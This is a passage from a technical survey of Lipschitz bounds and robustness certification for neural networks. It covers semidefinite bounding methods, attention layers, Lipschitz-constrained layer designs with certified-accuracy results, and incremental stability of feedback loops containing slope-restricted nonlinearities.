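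| 0.00032 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 6.0 × 10⁵ |
| Jacobian norm at the centre | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |

The norm of the Jacobian at the centre is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant, so an upper bound that equals this norm is exact. At larger radii, comparing the two is a poor way to judge the upper bound's accuracy, because the network may be much steeper elsewhere in the ball than at the centre.

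For the 30-layer network, the bound with one weight per neuron drops by a factor of about nine million when the radius shrinks from 0.2 to 0.04. The drop is this large because changes in the bounds compound from layer to layer. If the early bounds are small enough, the later ranges are narrow, most neurons there are decided, and the bounds stay small. Slightly larger early bounds leave more neurons undecided, which widens the ranges in the next layer, and the widening continues through the remaining layers.

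The closed formula never reaches the Jacobian norm because it replaces the lower end of every slope interval with zero. For example, if a leaky ReLU neuron's slope is known to be 1, the formula still uses the interval [0, 1].

The weight-per-neuron bound also rises slightly as the radius shrinks from 0.008 to 0.0016, although the paper describes the decrease as monotonic. The smaller value, obtained at radius 0.008, is also valid for the ball of radius 0.0016.

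In a separate test, Xu and Sivaranjani used random ELU networks with inputs in a ball of radius 1. The next table compares the local bounds with two global ones. For LipSDP-Neuron, they split the networks into blocks of 10 layers and multiplied the blocks' bounds. They used a laptop with the same specifications as in their tests of ECLipsE.

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron in blocks, global | ECLipsE, global | ECLipsE-Gen-Local, weight per neuron | Time for the local bound |
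|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 layers of 100 | 443 | 844 | 0.00005 | 11 min |
| 60 layers of 60 | 24.7 | 99.6 | 55.2 | 5 min |
| 60 layers of 100 | 5,743 | 12,623 | 6,496 | 18 min |
| 70 layers of 120 | 32,328 | 67,676 | 4,764 | 24 min |

The local bound is either tiny or roughly the same size as the global ones, which fits the explanation above. For 60 layers of 60 neurons, the full global program without blocks gave 3.41, so the local bound is 16 times larger than a bound that holds for all inputs. Computing the closed formula took only 3.4 seconds for the largest network, but its bound was 28 million.

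The gain was much smaller on a trained digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 ELU neurons, where restricting the region lowered the bound substantially only for very small perturbations. For the sampled pictures, the bound was about 78.7 at radius 1/2 and still about 78.6 at 1/8. It fell to about 57 at 1/32 and to between about 15 and 21 at 1/256.

For a second classifier, trained to have small derivatives, Xu and Sivaranjani report guaranteed radii that are on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product of the norms. This factor combines the gain from the semidefinite method with the gain from limiting the inputs to a region. Separating the two would require a comparison with a global semidefinite bound.

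### Dividing the region

A smaller region does not tighten the bound if the kinks stay inside it. With both biases zero, the two-neuron function is ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) = ReLU(x), whose true constant is 1. On the region from −r to r, both neurons are undecided for every r > 0, so the bound stays at 2.

Dividing the region at zero solves the problem. Both slopes are 0 on the left half, which gives a bound of 0, and 1 on the right half, which gives a bound of 1. The larger bound holds for the whole region, by the same segment argument that extended the Jacobian form to ReLU networks. In both cases, the argument covers any multiplier whose block M₂₂ is negative semidefinite.

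The region must be convex, so that the segment between any two inputs in the region stays inside it. For example, a function can equal 0 on [0, 1] and 10 on [1.1, 2]. Its Lipschitz constant is 0 on each interval, but it rises by 10 between 1 and 1.1.

A *branch-and-bound* search applies this idea repeatedly, computing a bound for every part and dividing the part with the largest bound until the result is good enough. Halving every input interval of a 784-pixel image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, so dividing by the sign of an undecided neuron's input is more practical for ReLU networks. With k undecided neurons, this creates at most 2ᵏ cases. Once all neurons are decided, the function is affine on each part and the bounds are exact, except for parts that contain no inputs but that the relaxation fails to rule out.

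The search takes exponential time in the worst case, as the hardness results for the Lipschitz constant suggest. Hashemi and colleagues used an exact mixed-integer programming method, which makes the same on-or-off decisions, as a reference. They used it on a small network, with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, because exact methods quickly become too slow as networks grow.

### Attention

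The attention layers of a transformer have no finite Lipschitz constant unless their inputs are restricted to a bounded region.

An attention layer receives a list of vectors, called tokens, and computes a query, a key and a value from each. The product of one token's query with another's key is a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

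Take the simplest case, in which the tokens are numbers and serve as their own queries, keys and values. For the first of three tokens x₁, x₂ and x₃, the scores are x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁x₃. At x₁ = 0, x₂ = a and x₃ = −a, all scores are zero and all weights are 1/3. Increasing x₁ slightly shifts weight from −a to a, and the derivative of the output is

1/3 + 2a²/3.

This is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. The value grows because the scores are products of tokens, which makes their sensitivity to one token grow with the size of the others, and because the output multiplies the resulting weights by the tokens again. Softmax does not cause the growth, since its own Lipschitz constant is 1/2. No multiplier with a negative definite block M₂₂ is valid for attention on all inputs, because such a multiplier would imply a Lipschitz bound.

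If all tokens lie between −R and R, the derivative with respect to x₁ is at most 1 + 2R². Many transformers normalise the tokens before each attention layer, which gives such a limit.

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* covers one attention head with fixed weights, where each token can vary within a ball or a box around its original value. It computes an upper bound on the head's output along a chosen direction, such as the head's contribution to the difference between two of the model's scores.

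Its constraints describe a single perturbed input, so they are not incremental. The unknowns are the tokens' displacements from their original values and the attention weights themselves. One constraint, for instance, requires the weights to add up to 1, whereas changes in the weights add up to 0. The result limits how far the output can move from its original value. It bounds the difference between the outputs for two perturbed inputs only by the total width of the output range, which does not shrink as the inputs approach each other. It therefore cannot replace a Lipschitz bound or a multiplier in the analysis of a larger system.

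The method shares some mathematics with the S-procedure. It collects all products of unknowns in one matrix and requires that matrix to be positive semidefinite, which is the dual form of the same relaxation. Additional constraints describe the exponential function in softmax.

The paper proves that the error of the bound shrinks with the square of the radius. The output changes in proportion to the radius, so the relative error goes to zero as the radius shrinks. For larger regions, no efficient method can always be accurate. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard if the token that supplies the query varies in a box together with one other token, but it can be done efficiently if the query is fixed.

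The experiments cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on five short texts. With perturbations of up to 0.1% of each token's length, the median gap was 0.9% of the range over which the output moves. With perturbations of up to 1%, it was 13.5%. For the fifth token of each text, CROWN, a fast method that bounds each operation above and below by linear functions, left a gap about 8 times as large at the smaller perturbation size and 22 times as large at the larger one. CROWN took about 0.02 seconds per head, compared with 22 seconds for the new method.

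Dividing the region helps here too. The paper splits the inputs by whether a score is above or below the middle of its range. This used 24 semidefinite programs per head and reduced the median gap on one text from 8.7% to 2.0% for perturbations of 1%.

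## Building networks that meet a Lipschitz bound by design

LipSDP tests a network after training. If the bound is too large, someone has to change the weights and test again. Imposing the matrix inequality during training is harder, because it contains products of unknown weights and multipliers, and the set of admissible weights is not convex. For example, the network w₁φ(w₀x) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for every φ with slopes in [0, 1] exactly when |w₀w₁| ≤ 1. The pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) satisfy this condition, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), has a product of about 4.5.

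Early methods projected the weights back onto the admissible set or added a penalty that grows near its boundary. According to Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, both become a computational bottleneck at around 1,000 neurons. The alternative is a formula that turns arbitrary numbers into admissible weights. In the example, let

w₀ = √2 sin θ / ψ and w₁ = √2 ψ cos θ

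for any angle θ and any ψ > 0. The product is sin 2θ, which never leaves [−1, 1]. Ordinary gradient descent can change θ and the logarithm of ψ freely, and the bound holds after every step.

### A residual layer with a built-in bound

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, apply this idea to the layer

f(x) = x − 2WT⁻¹φ(Wᵀx + b),

which they call an SDP-based Lipschitz layer, or SLL. Here W is any matrix with one column per neuron, and T is a diagonal matrix with positive entries for which T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite. The earlier function v − 2φ(v) is the case W = T = 1.

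To see that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, let δv = Wᵀδx and let δw be the change in the activation's output. Then δf = δx − 2WT⁻¹δw, and expanding the square gives

‖δf‖² = ‖δx‖² − 4δvᵀT⁻¹δw + 4δwᵀT⁻¹WᵀWT⁻¹δw.

Because T − WᵀW is positive semidefinite, replacing WᵀW by T can only increase the last term, which then becomes 4δwᵀT⁻¹δw. Hence

‖δf‖² ≤ ‖δx‖² − 4δwᵀT⁻¹(δv − δw).

The subtracted term is the standard slope constraint with weight 2/tᵢ for neuron i, so it is nonnegative and ‖δf‖ ≤ ‖δx‖. This is an S-procedure proof with weights fixed in advance, so it needs no solver.

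The earlier Householder activation, which includes MaxMin as a special case, is such a layer with φ = ReLU, T = I and W = −h.

### Computing T from W

The simplest choice is T = ‖W‖²I. It gives the *convex potential layer*, which Meunier and colleagues had derived in 2022 from a continuous dynamical system. Araujo and colleagues instead use

tᵢ = Σⱼ |gᵢⱼ| qⱼ/qᵢ,

where gᵢⱼ are the entries of WᵀW and the qᵢ are positive numbers that training adjusts along with W. To check that this T is admissible, take any vector u. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

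|uᵢuⱼ| ≤ ½(uᵢ²qⱼ/qᵢ + uⱼ²qᵢ/qⱼ).

Multiplying by |gᵢⱼ| and summing over all i and j yields uᵀWᵀWu ≤ uᵀTu.

For one input and two neurons with W = (2, 1), the matrix WᵀW has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Equal values of q give t₁ = 6 and t₂ = 3, and the layer is

f(x) = x − (2/3)φ(2x + b₁) − (2/3)φ(x + b₂).

Its slopes lie between −1 and 1, so it uses the whole allowance. Setting q₂ = q₁/2 gives t₁ = t₂ = 5, the norm-based choice. Here the values of q only determine how the two neurons share the allowance.

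The formula can make T larger than necessary when WᵀW has negative entries. For example, three neurons can have weight vectors of length √2 that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. WᵀW then has 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and T = 3I would be enough. The formula gives T = 4I when all the qᵢ are equal, and no other choice of q brings the average of the tᵢ below 4.

The same condition on T also makes the linear layer x ↦ WT^(−1/2)x + b 1-Lipschitz (its Lipschitz constant is at most 1). Choosing T = ‖W‖²I gives spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its norm. Putting the row sums of |WᵀW| on the diagonal of T gives the almost-orthogonal layer (AOL). If WᵀW = I, then T = I satisfies the condition and the layer is orthogonal.

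A small change to the formula can break the guarantee. Araujo and colleagues' first code used qⱼ/(qᵢ + 10⁻⁶) to avoid dividing by zero. With one neuron, W = 1 and q = 10⁻⁶, this gives T = 1/2 instead of 1, so the layer becomes x − 4φ(x), which can have slope −3. Researchers working on a later paper found the error, and Araujo and colleagues published corrected results in October 2023.

### Sandwich layers

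A stack of SLL layers is safe because each layer has a constant of at most 1, but this reasoning treats each layer separately. Wang and Manchester found a layer that loses nothing compared with LipSDP on the whole network. Their *Sandwich layer* is

g(x) = √2 AᵀΨφ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is diagonal with positive entries and AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. The formula with θ is the case A = cos θ, B = sin θ.

With p = Ψδw, the condition on A and B gives ‖Aᵀp‖² = ‖p‖² − ‖Bᵀp‖², and it follows that

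‖δx‖² − ‖δg‖² = 2δwᵀΨ²(δv − δw) + ‖δx − √2 Bᵀp‖².

The first term on the right is the slope constraint with the weights on the diagonal of Ψ², and the second is a square, so g is 1-Lipschitz.

Training works with two free matrices X and Y, from which the *Cayley transform* computes A and B. Let Z = X − Xᵀ + YᵀY, and set

Aᵀ = (I + Z)⁻¹(I − Z) and Bᵀ = −2Y(I + Z)⁻¹.

The inverse always exists because the symmetric part of Z is YᵀY. For a single neuron with Y = 1/2, this gives Z = 1/4, A = 0.6 and B = −0.8, whose squares add up to 1.

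In a chain of Sandwich layers, the output matrix of each layer merges with the input matrix of the next into an ordinary weight matrix, so the chain is a standard feedforward network. Wang and Manchester prove that a network satisfies the LipSDP inequality for a given bound exactly when its weights have this form. This holds because the squared length of δg equals δwᵀMδw, where M is the matrix that the ECLipsE recursion computes for that layer, so each layer passes on the full ellipsoid of possible changes.

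For example, half of the earlier two-neuron network,

½φ(2x + b₁) − ½φ(x + b₂),

has a LipSDP bound of 1. In Sandwich form, Ψ has the diagonal entries 1/2 and 1/√2, B is the column (1/√2, 1/2), and A has the rows (1/√2, 0) and (−1/2, 1/√2). The layer also produces a second output, φ(x + b₂)/√2, which the network ignores. The product of the norms is 1.58, or 1.5 after the best rescaling, so a design that keeps every norm at or below 1 excludes these weights.

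Wang and Manchester tested how close networks built from different types of layer come to the maximum slope their Lipschitz bound allows. They fitted networks with eight hidden layers to a square wave, because a network needs the steepest slope it can reach to fit the jumps well. The table gives the steepest slope they found as a percentage of the bound.

| Prescribed bound | AOL | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
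|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

In the Sandwich network with a Lipschitz bound of 1, the product of the weight matrices' norms is 65.9. The test makes tight bounds more likely, because training drives these networks' Lipschitz constants towards the imposed limit.

Convolutional Sandwich layers operate on the Fourier transform of an image, which requires treating the image as if it wrapped around at its edges. *LipKernel* (2024) parameterises the convolution kernels directly and can handle zero padding and pooling.

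### Equilibrium networks and recurrent models

In an equilibrium network, every neuron can feed into every other one, including itself. The neuron outputs solve the equation

w = φ(Dw + Ux + b),

and the network returns y = Yw + c. A feedforward network is the special case in which D connects each layer only to the next. For a general D, the equation can have several solutions. For example, w = 0 and w = 1 both satisfy w = ReLU(2w − 1).

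The slope constraint can exclude this. Suppose that 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ is positive definite for some diagonal Λ with positive entries. Two solutions for the same x have δv = Dδw, so

0 ≤ 2δwᵀΛ(Dδw − δw) = −δwᵀ(2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ)δw,

and therefore δw = 0. For a Lipschitz bound L, it is enough that the same matrix exceeds (YᵀY + ΛUUᵀΛ)/L. A formula for D can ensure both. Choose U, Y, Λ and V freely, along with a small ε > 0 and any matrix S with Sᵀ = −S, and set

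D = I − Λ⁻¹(H/2 + S), where H = VᵀV + εI + (YᵀY + ΛUUᵀΛ)/L.

Then 2Λ − ΛD − DᵀΛ equals H, as required. Max Revay, Ruigang Wang and Ian Manchester introduced direct formulas of this kind for equilibrium networks in 2020. Formulas for feedforward networks took longer because most blocks of their D must be zero, and this formula generally makes every block nonzero.

The *recurrent equilibrium network*, from the same three researchers, adds a state that carries information from one time step to the next. Its formulas limit the incremental gain and guarantee that two runs with the same input approach each other. However, the network is slow because it has to solve the equation for w iteratively at every time step.

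Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, avoid the equation by connecting a linear system to a 1-Lipschitz feedforward network. A simple loop of this type is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + 0.4g(xₖ + uₖ).

If g is 1-Lipschitz, each step multiplies the difference between two runs with the same input by at most 0.9, however deep g is. Barbara and colleagues compared the two designs on system identification, observer design, feedback control and the classification of images read as sequences. Their design performed similarly and was up to ten times faster to train and use. *Neural Networks in the Loop*, a May 2026 review by the same three authors, covers the wider subject.

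### From a bound to a certified radius

The guaranteed radius from the earlier two-label example has a general formula. For a Lipschitz bound L on the scores and a margin m, the difference between the highest score and the second highest, it is

m / (√2 L).

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, call this radius a certificate and stress that computing it takes only one evaluation of the network. They also give the formula for other norms. If perturbations and score changes are both measured by the largest change in any entry, 2 replaces √2.

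Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 1.3, 0.8 and −0.4. The margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is about 0.354. Multiplying all scores by 10 also multiplies L by 10, so the radius doesn't change. Training therefore has to enlarge the margins relative to L. Araujo and colleagues use a loss function with an offset that raises the margin required for a low loss, and they report that a larger offset raises certified accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy.

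*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The certificate alone shows only that the label is stable. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that misclassifies an image with high confidence can have a large certified radius for the wrong label.

Papers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The example above passes at 72/255, or 0.282, and fails at 108/255, or 0.424. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values. A perturbation of length 36/255 can change one value by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or every value by about 0.65 levels. A perturbation of length 1 can change every value by 4.6 levels.

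### Certified accuracies

CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, CIFAR-100 has 100 and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. The table gives percentages from Araujo and colleagues and from Wang and Manchester, with the corrected values for SLL.

| Dataset and network | Year | Ordinary accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, orthogonal (Cayley) | 2021 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 | – |
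| CIFAR-10, convex potential | 2022 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 48.0 | 33.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, AOL | 2022 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 | 23.7 |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | 2023 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100, AOL | 2022 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 26.3 | 20.7 | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | 2023 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 28.3 | 22.2 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100, Sandwich | 2023 | 46.3 | 35.3 | 26.3 | 20.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Sandwich | 2023 | 33.4 | 24.7 | 18.1 | 13.4 | – |

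Before the correction, SLL appeared to certify 27.3% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1 and to beat AOL at every radius. With the corrected code, it leads only at the smallest radius. On CIFAR-100, the Sandwich network has 26 million parameters to SLL's 236 million and scores within about two percentage points of it.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best results so far on these three datasets and on the much larger ImageNet. Its networks have up to two billion parameters, and at radius 1 they improve certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. The design uses orthogonal weight matrices and no semidefinite condition. Training updates the matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices instead of computing them from free parameters.

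LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts, which move some channels of the image by one position. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. For example, a kernel with two neighbouring entries a and b turns a single spike of height 1 into a signal of squared length a² + b², and two neighbouring spikes of height 1 into a signal of squared length 2(a² + b²) + 2ab. Preserving the original squared lengths, 1 and 2, requires a² + b² = 1 and ab = 0, so one entry must be zero.

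Language models are much harder to constrain this way. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the norms of all weight matrices during training, then added and multiplied the bounds of the components to get a bound for the whole network. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21.2% of the tokens in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. Matching the unconstrained model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. This model's behaviour was far from the worst case, however, and its largest activation on one batch of text was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

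### A challenge from the product of the norms

A loose bound hinders training a good network only if training cannot find weights for which the bound is tight. In *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, Kuang and colleagues therefore return to the product of the norms. They replace each neuron input v with the pair (cos v, sin v), whose derivative has length 1 because sin²v + cos²v = 1. The activation also has a trainable scale, which does not affect the bound. They add μ times the product of the norms to the loss, and every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of the current product to the target bound.

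They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with a hidden width of 100 for 200 epochs, using ten target bounds between 10 and 100. The table shows the average training loss for five of the bounds. "ReLU, product" is a ReLU network trained with the same penalty.

| Bound | Sandwich | Convex potential | SLL | ReLU, product | Sine–cosine, product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
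| 16.7 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 21.5 | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The sine–cosine network had the lowest loss at the seven bounds from 21.5 upwards, and the convex potential network had the lowest at the three tighter bounds. AOL had the highest loss at every bound. At the three loosest bounds, the training method alone was enough for the ReLU network with the penalty to beat the Sandwich network. At a bound of 10, the ReLU network's loss was six times that of the sine–cosine network, so the activation contributes a lot when the bound is tight.

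These differences in loss correspond to small differences in certified radius. For an image with only one other plausible label, the loss is about e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. At a bound of 100, the losses of the sine–cosine and Sandwich networks correspond to margins of 18.6 and 17.7, and to certified radii of 0.131 and 0.125. At a bound of 10, the radii are 0.57 for the convex potential network and 0.53 for the sine–cosine network. This conversion is rough, because images with small margins dominate an average loss, but it suggests that the tightest bounds give the largest certified radii. At a bound of 10, the convex potential, SLL and Sandwich networks all did better than the sine–cosine network.

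A penalty also influences the bound but doesn't guarantee that it meets the target. One of the final sine–cosine networks exceeded its target by 0.23%, whereas layers with built-in bounds meet theirs by construction.

In another experiment, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a learned norm. With 32 numbers per image, the sine–cosine network's squared error was 23% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear method. SLL and the convex potential network matched the linear method, and Sandwich's error was 11% higher.

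Both experiments used small fully connected networks on handwritten digits. Kuang and colleagues did not measure certified accuracy, and all the methods had similar test accuracy, from 98.05% to 98.79%. They did not try convolutional networks or harder images, where published certified accuracies still leave much room for improvement. They also did not compare their networks with LipNeXt, which also relies on the product of the norms but keeps it tight by using orthogonal matrices.

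## Stability of feedback loops that contain a nonlinearity

A feedback loop can be unstable even when the network's Lipschitz constant is bounded, because the rest of the loop can amplify the network's output. Stability here means that two trajectories with different starting states approach each other. The S-procedure can also prove stability, by showing that the constraints on the nonlinearity imply that the distance between the trajectories decreases.

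### The stability inequality

Take two trajectories of the loop

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Bwₖ, with vₖ = Cxₖ and wₖ = φ(vₖ),

and write δx for their difference at one step and δx⁺ for their difference at the next. Then δx⁺ = Aδx + Bδw and δv = Cδx. Biases and any external signal that both trajectories share cancel.

Let V(δx) = δxᵀPδx measure the squared distance between the trajectories, where P is a positive definite matrix. The aim is to find a number r below 1 with V(δx⁺) ≤ r²V(δx) for every pair of states. If the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], it is enough that

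r²δxᵀPδx − (Aδx + Bδw)ᵀP(Aδx + Bδw) − 2δwᵀΛ(Cδx − δw)

is never negative, where the diagonal matrix Λ again holds the neuron weights. In matrix form, the condition is that

| | δx | δw |
|---|---|---|
| **δx** | r²P − AᵀPA | −AᵀPB − CᵀΛ |
| **δw** | −BᵀPA − ΛC | 2Λ − BᵀPB |

is positive semidefinite. For a fixed r this is an LMI in P and Λ. For a function with another valid multiplier M, the quadratic form of M in (Cδx, δw) replaces the term with Λ.

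D'Alto and Corless published the criterion and its LMI form in 2013, in their work on incremental quadratic stability. *Assessing Linear Control Strategies for Zero-Speed Fin Roll Damping* (2025) applies it to fins that reduce a ship's roll, and points out that P depends only on the linear part of the loop. The same P therefore works for every nonlinearity in the class and for every disturbance, such as waves.

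In continuous time, the distance has to shrink at a rate c, and Gokhale and colleagues state the matching condition. The block r²P − AᵀPA becomes −PA − AᵀP − 2cP, and the term BᵀPB disappears. This makes the condition easier to satisfy. Compare

xₖ₊₁ = aφ(xₖ + b) and dx/dt = −x + aφ(x + b).

In the discrete loop, one step multiplies a difference by a number between 0 and a, so a must lie between −1 and 1 for the difference to shrink. In the continuous loop, the difference changes at a rate between −1 and a − 1 times its size, so it shrinks for every a below 1, including a = −100. Gokhale and colleagues prove that recurrent networks in general also have more admissible weight matrices in continuous time than in discrete time.

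### A loop that the small-gain test rejects

Consider

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ − φ(xₖ + b),

where φ has slopes in [0, 1]. A small-gain test multiplies the gains of the two parts. The linear part turns a constant signal of size 1 into a state of size 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and φ has Lipschitz constant 1. The product is 2, so the test fails.

The slope constraint proves stability in one line:

(0.5δx − δw)² = 0.25δx² − δw(δx − δw).

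The subtracted term is nonnegative, so the distance at least halves at each step for any bias. In the LMI, this bound corresponds to P = 1, Λ = 1/2 and r = 1/2, which make every entry of the matrix zero. No smaller r is possible, because a constant φ halves the distance exactly.

The small-gain test cannot prove that this loop is stable, because φ and −φ have the same gain and the test would therefore also have to pass with +φ in place of −φ. With +φ, the difference between two trajectories can grow by a factor of 1.5 at each step.

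For a single nonlinearity with slopes in [0, 1], the LMI is equivalent to the older *circle criterion*, which requires the frequency response of the linear part from −w to v to have a real part above −1 at every frequency. If we multiply φ by a factor g in the example, the frequency response traces a circle that crosses the real axis at −2g/3 and 2g. The criterion holds for g below 1.5, which is exactly when 0.5 − g is above −1. The small-gain test requires the whole circle to lie inside the unit disc, so it holds only for g below 0.5.

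### Choosing the measure of distance

With more than one state, the choice of P matters. Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025), in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*, study a loop that we can write as

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ − 2gφ(xₖ + 0.46xₖ₋₁ + dₖ),

where d is an external input and φ has slopes in [0, 1]. The state consists of xₖ and xₖ₋₁. Let g = 0.6, and suppose that two trajectories differ by (1, 0) at a point where φ is flat. One step later they differ by (0.5, 1), so their Euclidean distance has grown. But the measure

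V = δxₖ² + 0.4δxₖδxₖ₋₁ + 0.4δxₖ₋₁²

has fallen from 1 to 0.85. In fact V falls by at least 1/18 at every step. Its next value is a convex function of the slope, so it is enough to check the slopes 0 and 1, where the largest ratios of the new value to the old one are 17/18 and about 0.87.

The circle criterion holds in this loop for g up to about 0.651. Beyond that, convergence itself fails for some inputs. Suppose the input alternately places both trajectories on a flat and a steep part of φ. A difference of (1, 0) first becomes 0.5, and then

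0.5 · 0.5 − 2g(0.5 + 0.46) = 0.25 − 1.92g.

For g = 0.9 this is −1.478, and repeating the pattern multiplies the difference by that factor every two steps. The absolute value of 0.25 − 1.92g exceeds 1 when g exceeds 0.651, so the test is not conservative for this loop. For other loops, the test can fail to prove convergence that can be proved only with a non-quadratic measure of distance.

At g = 0.9, the loop is nevertheless stable for every fixed slope between 0 and 1, so the growth comes entirely from switching between slopes. Kalman's conjecture that a loop is stable if every fixed slope in the allowed interval makes it stable is false in general. However, Drummond, Guiver and Turner (2025), in *A note on incremental stability of externally positive Lurie systems*, prove that it holds for loops whose linear part turns nonnegative inputs into nonnegative outputs and whose nonlinearity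 satisfies a generalised incremental gain bound. They also prove several incremental stability properties for these loops.

### Bounding the incremental gain

Suppose that the loop has an external input d and an output e. To show that its incremental gain is at most √γ, it is enough that

V(δx⁺) − V(δx) + ‖δe‖² − γ‖δd‖² ≤ 0

whenever δv and δw satisfy the constraint on φ. When we add this up over time, the values of V cancel except at the two ends, which leaves

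Σ‖δeₖ‖² ≤ γ Σ‖δdₖ‖² + V(δx₀).

The S-procedure again produces an LMI. It is linear in γ as well as in P and Λ, so a semidefinite program can minimize γ.

For the scalar loop xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ − φ(xₖ + b) + dₖ with output x, the program finds γ = 4. The proof is the identity

4δd² − δx² = 2(δx⁺)² − 2δx² + 4δw(δx − δw) + 2(0.5δx − δw − δd)².

The incremental gain is therefore at most 2. No smaller bound holds for the whole class, because when φ is constant, a permanent change of 1 in d moves the state by an amount that approaches 2.

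### Components with memory

Many loops also contain parts that the designer knows only roughly, such as an actuator with a delay or a vibration that the model leaves out. Their output depends on earlier inputs, so a constraint on present values alone can fail. Take a delay of one step, qₖ = pₖ₋₁. If two inputs differ by 1 at one step and agree at the next, δp² − δq² equals −1 at that next step. But if both signals start at zero, the running total up to any step K is

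Σ(δpₖ² − δqₖ²) = δp_K²,

which is never negative.

A constraint on such totals is an *incremental integral quadratic constraint*. It is called "integral" because the sum is an integral in continuous time. The constraint is *hard* if the total is nonnegative at every finite time, as it is for the delay.

The quadratic form can also apply to a filtered signal r, a linear combination of present and past values of p and q. For the delay, a filter that stores the previous input can produce rₖ = qₖ − pₖ₋₁, which is always zero, so the constraint −δrₖ² ≥ 0 describes the delay exactly. The filter's memory becomes part of the state in the LMI, which makes the matrix slightly larger.

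The stability proof changes in one respect, because V no longer has to fall at every step. Wang and colleagues derive

V(δxₖ₊₁) ≤ (1 − ε)V(δxₖ) − δrₖᵀMδrₖ,

where δx now includes the filter's state and ε is positive. At a single step the last term can be positive and V can rise. Over any number of steps from the start, however, these terms contribute at most zero in total, so ε times the sum of all values of V cannot exceed V(δx₀). A sum of infinitely many nonnegative numbers is finite only if the numbers tend to zero, so the two trajectories converge.

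Some components satisfy such a constraint only over an infinite time horizon. *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability* (2024) covers this case with constraints stated in terms of frequencies. The constraint must hold for the component multiplied by any factor from 0 to 1, because the proof starts without the component and introduces it gradually. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Incremental Stability of Feedback Systems*, Qin and Karimi (2025) look for conditions that guarantee stability and that every stable loop of a given kind must meet.

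Stability analysis also requires that the loop have a solution. If a component's output feeds back into its own input within the same step, there may be no solution or several. In *An Input-Output Approach to Incremental Feedback Stability*, Su and Khong show that a loop has exactly one causal solution when its two parts satisfy complementary hard incremental constraints defined by a single matrix without a filter.

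### Why Zames–Falb multipliers fail

In ordinary stability analysis, filtered constraints also sharpen the description of a known nonlinearity. O'Shea proposed the most widely used family, and Zames and Falb put it on a firm basis in 1968. Its simplest member applies to any φ with slopes in [0, 1] and φ(0) = 0. For 0 ≤ h < 1, summing over all time steps gives

Σ wₖ[(vₖ − wₖ) − h(vₖ₋₁ − wₖ₋₁)] ≥ 0.

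The proof for ReLU uses v − w = min(v, 0) and wₖ(vₖ − wₖ) = 0. Each term therefore reduces to −h wₖ min(vₖ₋₁, 0), which is nonnegative. Other members of the family use several delays, or even future values, with nonnegative weights that add up to less than 1.

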